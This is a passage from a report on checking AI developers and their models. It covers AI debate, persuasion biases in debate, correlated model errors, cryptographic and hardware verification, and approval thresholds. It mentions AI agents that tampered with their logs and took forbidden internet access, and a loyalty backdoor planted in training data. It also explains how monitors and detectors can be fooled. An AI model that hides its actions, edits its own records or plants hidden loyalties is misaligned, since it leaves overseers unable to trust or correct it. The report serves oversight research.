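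Rival companies would be more useful as critics if a regulator or an independent auditor chose the models, let each company submit attacks, and decided which attacks succeeded. Companies would still be tempted to go easy on each other, but one that missed flaws everyone else found would look incompetent or complicit.

### Debate between AI systems

Developers have begun to use AI critics as well as human ones. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment. Such a review is cheap and might catch real errors, but the developer trained the critic, which is judging the safety of its own model family.

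*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes setting two AI systems against each other. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The paper presents debate mainly as a way to train models, since a system that keeps losing when it lies should learn to be honest. The same format could also be used to review a finished safety case.

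The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting prime numbers shows how that could work. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 170. Her opponent, Bob, asks how many are below 500 and how many are above. The correct figures are 95 and 73, so to reach 170 she has to lie about at least one half. Bob picks a half she lied about and asks her to divide it in the same way, and they keep going. After about ten rounds, Alice is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A range of a trillion numbers would take only about 40 rounds.

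Irving and colleagues used this kind of argument to prove that a judge who can do only a modest amount of calculation can settle any question in a class called PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. Without a debate, the judge can answer a much smaller set of hard questions alone, and somewhat more if somebody supplies an answer to check. In the debate, the judge sees only the one path through the calculation that the debaters dispute.

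The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge always answers the final small question correctly, so Irving and colleagues called it an analogy. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

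Like other checks by AI systems, debate still depends on the developer. A debate about whether a training run was safe is of little use if the developer has withheld the logs from both sides.

### Arguments too tangled to check

Real arguments may not divide as neatly as a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a large program is safe and supports this with 1,000 smaller claims, one of which is false. Bob may be certain that something is wrong, perhaps because the program failed a test, but not know which claim is false. If he can challenge only one and picks at random, he will choose a true one 999 times out of 1,000, and Alice will win. This can happen even if Alice doesn't know where the error is either. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It came up in early experiments with people, before anyone had a theory of it.

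An earlier answer, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), was a set of rules under which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with far more. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works.

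*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He gives each claim a probability of being true, and Alice must choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that claim. If Alice cannot find a probability that is clearly wrong, Bob wins.

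Bob could give each of the 1,000 claims in the example a probability of 99.9%. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%, so Alice has not shown that the program is safe. She does not know which claim is false, and proving that another deserves 100% instead of 99.9% would barely help her.

But Bob could say the same thing if all 1,000 claims were true, so an honest Alice would lose too. The method therefore works for honest provers only if their argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right is not stable, but a set of overlapping tests may well be if any few of them could be wrong without making the program unsafe.

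Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if its argument is stable. They also prove that an honest estimator using a comparable amount of computation can win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable. The method therefore errs toward rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. That is usually the better error for oversight, although a developer whose true but unstable safety case keeps failing will be tempted to look for another judge.

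The paper is also an example of successful review. An early version had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Even expert readers can easily miss a flaw in a definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and joined as co-authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

### When the better talker wins

A debate also fails if the judge is misled by rhetoric. Early experiments were encouraging. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that people judging debates about texts they could not read chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. But these debaters were not specifically trying to exploit weaknesses in human judgment.

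Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested debate on four detective stories with known solutions. AI systems argued over each story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four tricks: placing a favourable point early to colour what followed, slipping in logical fallacies, adding impressive jargon, or saying more. They applied each trick sometimes to the true accusation and sometimes to the false one. This produced 64 manipulated debates and four ordinary ones.

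Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for being right. The tricks moved judgments toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise have split evenly, a shift of that size would give the manipulative side a majority of about 59 to 41, whether or not it was right. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

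The experiment is tough on debate because the researchers rewrote one side's statements and left the other side's unchanged. The opponent therefore never had a chance to point out the fallacy or translate the jargon, which is its role in a debate. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that had shifted at least one AI judge's verdict and pushed none the other way, which would tend to make the effect larger. But the tricks followed a fixed recipe. A model that had learned from thousands of debates which arguments work on people might find much better tricks, and training by debate would reward it for doing so.

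Judges could do better with training, more time and the right to question both sides. The participants in Liu and colleagues' study were paid members of the public who expected to spend about 15 minutes on the task. A panel of engineers reviewing a safety case would know more, but experts also have habits, and jargon from their own field may make them less critical.

### Are models from different companies independent?

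If a developer should not review its models with its own AI, it could use models from several other companies instead. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested that in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using results from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong choices would have matched about a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models also tended to make similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

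Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They developed a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Mistakes also became more similar as models became more capable. A critic model from another company might therefore miss the same flaws as the developer's own model, and rate the work highly because it would have made the same mistakes.

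Both studies used models that are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reviewing safety cases. Some of the agreement may also come from questions whose official answer is wrong, because the best models will all be marked wrong on those. Still, overseers should no longer assume that different models make independent mistakes. An overseer who wants to count three models as three reviewers should first measure how often they miss the same planted flaws.

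These findings also limit the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, by the technologist Eric Drexler, that people can safely use competing AI systems without trusting any of them. In Drexler's design, people choose a plan with advice from competing systems, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and other systems check budgets and progress. The design relies on using many varied systems and restricting communication between them to prevent collusion.

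That is a good answer to models that collude to deceive people. But models can also all miss the same flaw without colluding or communicating. Limiting their communication doesn't prevent this, and adding more models helps only if the new ones detect something the others miss. Drexler's design therefore depends mostly on diversity among the models. A developer can easily give them opposing aims by rewarding one for defending a plan and another for attacking it, but giving them different training histories is much harder when companies train their models on much of the same text.

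The critics Drexler proposes can still be valuable when at least one of them sees the flaw and can demonstrate it. If a reviewer finds a failing test or a missing log entry, the judge can check it regardless of who trained the reviewer or why it was looking. The critics' objections are much safer to rely on than their approval. An overseer can make it more likely that a critic finds the flaw by including human specialists, choosing models whose past mistakes overlap least, and giving each critic different evidence to start from.

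## Verification that does not rely on anyone's word

A critic who finds a missing log entry can prove it to a judge only if nobody could have rewritten the log first. OpenAI's agents tampered with their logs, and METR samples records that OpenAI keeps. Cryptographers and arms-control negotiators have worked on this kind of problem for decades. Their methods let an outsider check certain facts about how a developer trained or used a model without trusting the developer or seeing its secrets. Audits at AAL-4 would depend on these methods.

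Much of the work on AI starts from a plan by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, for monitoring the chips that train large models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, later divided the problem into four claims that an inspector has to check:

- The developer trained and ran its models in the way it declared.
- The declared models, data and code comply with the rules.
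- The developer's known data centres did no other large computation.
- The developer has no hidden data centres.

A developer that wants to cheat will cheat on whichever claim is hardest to check, so the arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest check. Most of the cryptographic methods address the first claim.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
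| Tamper-evident log | Records, as people or machines create them | Proof that a record is in the log and unchanged | Tiny | The records were true when made, and outsiders compare copies of the log |
| Commitment | Weights, data or code | A fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them | Tiny if done once; perhaps a few per cent of training if done at every step | The developer really used what it committed to |
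| Re-running samples | Saved copies of the weights, and the data used between them | A match or a mismatch | A small share of the training, plus storage and calibration | The re-run machines are sound, and nobody can fake a matching history |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Committed weights, a prompt and a response | A proof that the weights produced the response | Often tens of times the original computation | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |
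| Secure enclave | An encrypted model and an encrypted test | A score signed by the chip | From very little to about double on similar hardware | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to attack |

### Logs that show tampering

All of these methods use hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

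In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose a monitor records an alert in June and somebody deletes it in July. The hash in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it, so whoever deleted the alert has to recompute every later entry, which changes the final hash. An outsider who received the old final hash can detect the change. If no outsider has that hash, the developer can rebuild the whole chain undetected.

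A Merkle tree makes it quick to check one record among millions. A computer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a record is one of a million, the developer hands over the record and 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. The inspector recomputes the root and compares it with the copy received earlier. The 20 hashes take up less than a kilobyte, and the other records stay secret.

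The web has used this technique at large scale for years. Browsers rely on certificates, issued by companies called certificate authorities, to tell a real website from an impostor. In 2011 intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued themselves false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees. Anyone can search the logs, and an operator who removes a certificate leaves evidence. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without a log operator's signed promise to include them.

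Outsiders have also used the logs to correct a company's account of its own conduct. In 2015 Google noticed that Symantec, a certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec then raised its count to more than 2,600.

Certificate Transparency works because browsers refuse unlogged certificates and website owners have a reason to look for false ones. An AI developer's internal log has neither advantage. The developer's chips will run a job whether or not it is logged, and the records are secret, so only an authorised auditor could search them. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the log to different auditors, so the auditors would have to compare the root hashes they received.

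### Committing to a model and its data

A developer can publish the hash of a secret file now, which is called a commitment, and reveal the file later. The developer adds a random number to the file before hashing it so that rivals cannot discover the contents by hashing their guesses.

Checks of training data, like the one that detected the loyalty Lamerton and Roger had planted, would be much more useful if developers had to commit to the data before training. A developer with something to hide could otherwise give the auditor a cleaned copy, but a commitment would let the auditor detect the swap.

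In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to verify an entire training run. The developer would first commit to the model's design, training data and starting weights. At every training step, the chips would compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer and add them to a hash chain. The auditor would choose which steps to check only after the developer could no longer alter the chain.

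The main cost comes from making training repeatable. Chips that do many additions at once may do them in a different order each time, so rounding produces slightly different answers. Forcing a fixed order slowed training of a seven-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the whole scheme would add $2 million to $10 million to a $100 million run. Nobody has measured this at full scale, and the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each word, both of which are now important at the leading companies.

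### Re-running pieces of the training

A developer could commit to one data set and train on another. To find out, an inspector can repeat part of the training. In Shavit's plan this takes five steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and stores a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints.
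3. An inspector picks a chip, reads a stored hash and asks for the transcript that leads to those weights.
4. The inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeats the training between them.
5. The transcript passes if the repeated training ends close enough to the second checkpoint.

The method relies on how much information the weights carry about their training. A model has billions of weights, and each depends on most of the earlier training, so a developer would struggle to invent a different training history that produces the same weights. No one has proved this, however, and researchers have already faked transcripts that passed an early version of the check. A developer could also pass off one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number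 generator produced.

Committing to the data in advance would make faking harder, because the developer would not yet know which weights the chips will record. It is unclear how to do this for reinforcement learning, where the model's own behaviour generates the data.

*SciCheck* (2026) reports results for a system that checks training, using networks of only 300,000 parameters. Repeating ten segments of training took 0.38 seconds for a network that took 24.8 seconds to retrain, and 0.88 seconds for one that took 7.0. But the system also needs a complete training run of its own to establish how much variation is innocent, which brings the total time to between 1.7 and 2.3 times that of retraining. That would be too slow for routine checks of a frontier model, so inspectors would need a faster way to decide how much variation to tolerate.

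### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *m* of them at random. Each check misses the fraud with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks miss them all with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching the developer. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* checks, where *p* is the fraction of records that are false.

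Checking a sample of three hundred records works about as well for ten billion records as for ten thousand, so inspectors can use sampling even on enormous systems.

The developer must not be able to predict the sample. If neither side trusts the other to choose it, each can commit to a secret number, and then both can reveal their numbers and use the total to select the sample. The total is unpredictable as long as one side chose its number at random. The check must also recognise false records reliably. If it recognises only half of them, a 1% fraud is as hard to find as a 0.5% fraud would be with a perfect check, and the chance of finding at least one false record in 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

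Small frauds are a more serious problem because random checks, which are good at exposing large undeclared changes to a training run, are likely to miss them. Suppose an insider tries to plant a loyalty in a model by slipping 500 poisoned documents into a billion. Three hundred random checks would have about one chance in 7,000 of finding one, and a 95% chance would require six million checks. A program could instead scan all of the committed data, which would take much less computation than repeating the training, but it would need a way to recognize poisoned documents.

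### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs. Roughly, the developer's computer turns the calculation into a huge set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. It then answers random challenges about those values, and would almost certainly fail if any step had been faked. The computer derives the challenges by hashing the commitments, so the developer cannot choose easy ones.

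In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). A user could tell if the company had substituted a cheaper model or an attacker had altered the answer. An overseer could confirm that the model answering the public was the one the auditors had examined.

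Anthropic's FlashProve prototype has an overhead of 70 to 95 times when proving a model's answers, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. That rules out proving every answer from a popular chatbot, but it might be acceptable for a few important ones. Proving is also getting faster. *Sable* (2026) describes a newer system that needs 40 to 64 times less proving time, per parameter and unit of text, than zkLLM. Some of that gain comes from better hardware, and *Sable* does not yet keep the model's weights secret.

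Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that existing systems produce proofs for a simplified, whole-number version of the model. The version companies run rounds its numbers differently, so the two can disagree on long texts, and an honest company would then be unable to produce a proof. Song's alternative checks random samples of the real computation. At its default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Song argues that this is acceptable because the usual shortcuts, such as switching to a smaller model, alter nearly all of the computation. Reducing the share a company could skip to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work, because smaller frauds take more samples to find.

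*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a seven-billion-parameter model's calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove it. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee because it opens only a sample of the committed values and replaces some cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how AI models behave.

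Proving every step of training would take far too long. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving one pass through 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took 41 to 59 seconds on models with just over a billion parameters. A trillion tokens of training data would require about two billion such passes. At 50 seconds each, one machine would need about 3,000 years, not counting the part of training that updates the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a sample of the steps, and think a working demonstration could be ready in about three years.

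### Enclaves and signed statements from chips

Trusting hardware takes far fewer resources. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs inside. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement of what software it is running, using a secret key that its maker built in. Anyone can check the signature.

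*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines the two to run safety tests when a developer will not reveal its weights and an auditor will not reveal its questions. The enclave starts from software that both sides have inspected and creates an encryption key, and the chip attests to the software and the key. The developer uses the key to send its model, and the auditor uses it to send the test. The enclave runs the test and releases only an overall score, with a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The statement is stored in a public log, so people who later use the model in another enclave can check that its hash matches the one in the log.

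Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small open model on Amazon's enclaves, which could not use graphics chips. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the slow processor accounted for most of the remaining difference. They expected graphics chips with built-in enclave support to reduce the overhead to about five times. That estimate now looks pessimistic for some uses. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Nvidia's Hopper chips run calculation-heavy work at close to normal speed in enclave mode, though work that moves a lot of data is slower.

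The weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip's maker and the quality of the chip's security. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Makers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. Even on Nvidia's newer B300 servers, a customer can verify the chips but not all of the software that controls the connections between them.

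AI companies also have physical access to the chips, which most attackers lack. Shavit notes that security specialists generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to defeat the chips' protections, and proposes that inspectors look for the damage that most such attacks leave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers. Someone who required all the results to agree would be fooled only if every enclave was compromised, but a flaw in any one of them could leak the model's weights.

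### Computing that nobody logged

Suppose a developer logs all of its declared work honestly but trains a secret model on other chips. None of the records is false, so *p* is zero and the sampling formula gives a zero chance of detection, however many records the inspector checks. The inspector therefore has to account for the chips as well as the records, as in an AAL-3 audit.

Shavit would first have governments count advanced chips as they left the factory and keep a directory of who owned each one. This was feasible because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors would choose chips from the directory at random, confirm that the owner still had them, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. They would need to find evidence of the secret run on only one chip.

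Large training runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. About 770 inspections a year of an owner with 100,000 H100 chips would give a 90% chance of detecting a run of around 10^25 calculations within a month of its end. Detecting a run the size of GPT-3, which is about thirty times smaller, with the same probability would require about 24,000 inspections a year. Shavit estimated that some 230 inspectors could watch for the larger runs across ten million chips worldwide, each more powerful than an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

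Those figures assume that every chip has the right logging firmware, but companies have already bought millions of chips without it. Sensors outside the chips could help monitor these. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and trained a program to recognize the declared work, including idling, reading prompts and generating text, and to flag anything else. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, even when the operator had disguised it in one of five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds.

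This is the most encouraging measurement so far, but it comes from one chip, a small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. The detector produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on any.

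The operator could also sabotage the detector while it was learning. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings used to set the alarm's threshold. The detector then missed all of one kind of hidden training. It still flagged ordinary, undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only on that would have thought it was working.

Another approach is to monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre, because a secret model is of little use if its results cannot get out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that hashes all of this data. Inspectors would later pick hashes at random, and the developer would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that declared work accounts for it. The gateway would also rewrite unused parts of each message and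 alter its timing, since a developer could hide information in either. The researchers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

None of these sensors can detect a data centre that inspectors do not know about. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections and a test of how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. In-person visits need no new technology, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

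Baker and colleagues therefore also rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, and that many people are hard to keep quiet. But this protection weakens as AI agents take over research, because a secret project will need fewer people who could expose it.

### When each side suspects the equipment

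A sensor in a data centre is one more thing that the developer and the inspector may distrust. The developer may worry that the inspector built it to steal model weights, and the inspector may worry that the developer rigged it to miss violations. Rival governments would have the same fears about each other's equipment.

Nuclear inspectors face this problem when they need to confirm that an object is a warhead, because a detector good enough to do so could also reveal the warhead's design. The host will not let the inspector's detector near the warhead, and the inspector has no reason to trust the host's detector. One solution is an information barrier, which keeps the detailed measurements inside a sealed box and shows only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built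 a prototype together.

Baker and colleagues apply similar ideas to AI. The two sides would design each device together, publish the design and keep it as simple as possible. They would then take apart a random sample of the devices to check that the factory followed the design. Suppose the host supplies 20 sensors, and the inspector picks 10 at random to dismantle and installs the rest. If the host has rigged one sensor, it has a 50% chance of escaping dismantling. If the host has rigged five, the chance that all five escape is under 2%. Alternatively, the inspector could supply the devices and the host could choose which to dismantle.

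Dismantling a device to look for sabotage works only if the examiners can recognise it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker, whose changes might be too small to find. Their gateway therefore contains no processor that both sides must trust. A passive optical splitter copies its outgoing hashes into two fibres. The developer can read everything the inspector receives and confirm that it contains only the correct hashes, but cannot alter the inspector's copy.

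Larger checks, such as repeating part of a training run, need a cluster of computers that both sides trust. The inspector could supply and guard the machines, while the developer controlled the room and everything that left it. If each check released only a pass or a fail, the weights would be safe from the inspector, because a thousand results would reveal at most a thousand bits, and a model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly 16 trillion.

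The disadvantage of an information barrier is that the inspector sees a red light but not what caused it. The developer can say that the equipment is faulty, and the inspector cannot look inside to check. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to respond to a red light. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary pause in the use of the chips.

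### Knowing what ran is not knowing that it is safe

These methods can show which computation a developer ran, but not whether the resulting model is safe or honest. Suppose an enclave attests that a model refused all 500 dangerous requests in a test. The attestation makes it much harder for the developer to invent the score or release a different model, but it doesn't rule out that the model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it. Similarly, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a model gave a particular answer, but not that the answer is true.

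Rules are easiest to verify when they concern plain facts, such as how much computing power a training run used, which data went into it, or whether a company deployed the model that auditors tested. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on computing power or a benchmark score may not capture what rule-makers care about, such as preventing harmful capabilities. They leave the choice of rules to separate research.

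The same limit applied in the Hugging Face attack. A gateway outside OpenAI's control could have recorded the agents' forbidden internet traffic from late May, and a hash chain with copies stored elsewhere would have exposed later changes to the logs. But OpenAI's staff already had evidence of forbidden internet access around that time and did not understand it.

A loyalty planted in a model could pass every check described here. If someone hid it in ordinary-looking training documents before the developer committed to its data, the developer would still train on exactly the data it declared. The re-runs would match, and the proofs would correctly show that the disloyal model had answered.

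## How many approvals to require

Even with evidence that nobody can forge, some reviewers will misjudge what it means. A threshold rule, also called a *k*-of-*n* rule, requires at least *k* of the *n* reviewers to approve a release. A three-of-five rule is a majority vote, while a five-of-five rule gives every reviewer a veto.

### Two kinds of mistake

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argued that the way an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects how their errors combine. They compared a hierarchy, where a project needs approval from two reviewers in turn, with what they called a polyarchy, where either reviewer can approve it alone. They proved that the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones, because the second reviewer rejects some of each kind that the first approved.

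Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five reviewers approves a dangerous release with probability 0.2 and rejects a safe one with probability 0.1, and that their mistakes are independent. If all five must approve, a dangerous release passes with probability 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. A safe release passes with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, so the rule blocks 41% of safe releases.

For other thresholds, if each reviewer approves with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *j* of *n* approve is

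C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers from *n*. Adding up the results for every *j* from *k* to *n* gives the chance that the release passes. For example, there are ten ways to choose three reviewers out of five, so exactly three approve a dangerous release with probability 10 × 0.2^3 × 0.8^2, or 5.1%. Adding the chances of four and five approvals brings the total to 5.8%.

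| Approvals needed, out of five | Dangerous releases that pass | Safe releases blocked | Dishonest approvers who cannot force a release alone | Dishonest refusers who cannot block one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.001% | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.05% | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8.1% | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 41% | 4 | 0 |

The best threshold depends on how common dangerous releases are, and on how bad it is to approve a dangerous release or reject a safe one. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, found that a majority is best if reviewers make both kinds of mistake equally often and a project chosen at random would break even on average. A worse set of projects calls for a higher threshold.

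Suppose one in ten proposed releases is dangerous. With the five reviewers above, requiring four approvals is better than requiring three if a dangerous release does at least about 13 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Requiring all five is better than requiring four only if it does at least about 460 times as much harm. That might well be true of a release that could contribute to a catastrophe, but not of one that could only embarrass the company.

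Adding reviewers can reduce both kinds of mistake. Requiring six approvals from nine reviewers lets through only 0.3% of dangerous releases and blocks 0.8% of safe ones, and both rates are lower than with three of five. Sah and Stiglitz also found that the best threshold rises as a committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. A company that keeps a unanimity rule while adding reviewers will block more safe releases.

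Reviewers may also adjust their own standards to the rule. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers in a hierarchy should be more lenient than those in a polyarchy, because someone else will check whatever they approve. This can be sensible when approval must be unanimous. If each of the five reviewers relaxed enough to pass 30% of dangerous releases and reject only 5% of safe ones, the panel would pass 0.2% of dangerous releases and block 23% of safe ones. But reviewers who rely on someone else's check may also become less careful, which increases both kinds of mistake.

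### When one deception fools everyone

These figures depend heavily on reviewers making independent mistakes. Suppose that 5% of dangerous releases come with a deception that fools all five reviewers, such as doctored test results, and that the reviewers' mistakes about the rest are independent. If all reviewers must approve, the chance that a dangerous release passes is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00032, or about 5% instead of 0.03%. Adding four more reviewers would leave that chance at about 5% but raise the share of safe releases blocked from 41% to 61%. Giving one reviewer a separate source of evidence, so that the same deception no longer fools everyone, would help far more.

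Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, worked out the effect of partly shared mistakes. In their model, each reviewer's judgment combines a part that all the reviewers share with a part that is the reviewer's own. The individual parts cancel out as the committee grows, but the shared part does not. If each reviewer is right with probability *p*, and the correlation between their underlying judgments is ρ, the error rate of a very large majority vote approaches

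Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the limit is about 14%. An endless supply of such reviewers would therefore reduce the error rate only from 20% to 14%.

Li and Hai measured an average correlation close to 0.6 between openly available AI models from different families, using 28 models and 174,384 votes on tasks such as checking code and verifying claims. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority answer barely helped. Choosing a threshold based on how harmful each of the two mistakes is, and allowing for correlation, reduced losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. Roughly four-fifths of that reduction came from considering the harms, which a committee can do without measuring any correlations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models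 did worse than the best single model.

Li and Hai also point out that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than it seems. In the example with the 5% deception, if one release in ten is again dangerous, a release that all five reviewers approve has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, while one that exactly four approve has only a 0.2% chance. This is because the deception always produces five approvals, so a single dissent rules it out. This is a reason to check, after a unanimous vote, whether the reviewers all relied on the same evidence. It doesn't justify preferring releases with a dissenter, since a developer who knew of that preference could arrange for one.

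### Reviewers who lie

A dishonest reviewer can approve a release known to be dangerous, or refuse a safe one to harm the company or extract a favour. Suppose that a release needs *k* approvals from *n* reviewers, *f* of whom are dishonest and work together. The dishonest reviewers cannot force an approval if *k* is greater than *f*, because at least one honest reviewer must also agree. They cannot block a release that every honest reviewer supports if *k* is at most *n* − *f*, because the honest reviewers can reach the threshold without them.

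Both conditions hold only if some whole number *k* is at least *f* + 1 and at most *n* − *f*, which requires

*n* ≥ 2*f* + 1

To withstand one dishonest reviewer, a system therefore needs at least three reviewers and must require two approvals. To withstand two, it needs at least five reviewers and must require three approvals. A designer who worries only about wrongful approval could use *f* + 1 reviewers, where *f* is the number of dishonest reviewers to withstand, and require all of them to approve, but any one of them could then block every approval.

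Meeting this bound is a weak guarantee, because honest reviewers also make mistakes. In the three-of-five example, suppose two reviewers are dishonest and always approve. A dangerous release then passes if any of the three honest reviewers approves it by mistake, which happens 49% of the time. Raising the threshold to four reduces this to 10%, but two dishonest reviewers could then block every release by refusing. With seven reviewers and five approvals required, a dangerous release backed by two dishonest reviewers would still need mistaken approvals from three of the five honest ones, which happens 5.8% of the time. If the two dishonest reviewers always refused instead, all five honest reviewers would have to approve, and 41% of safe releases would be blocked.

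### When nobody can count the votes for everyone

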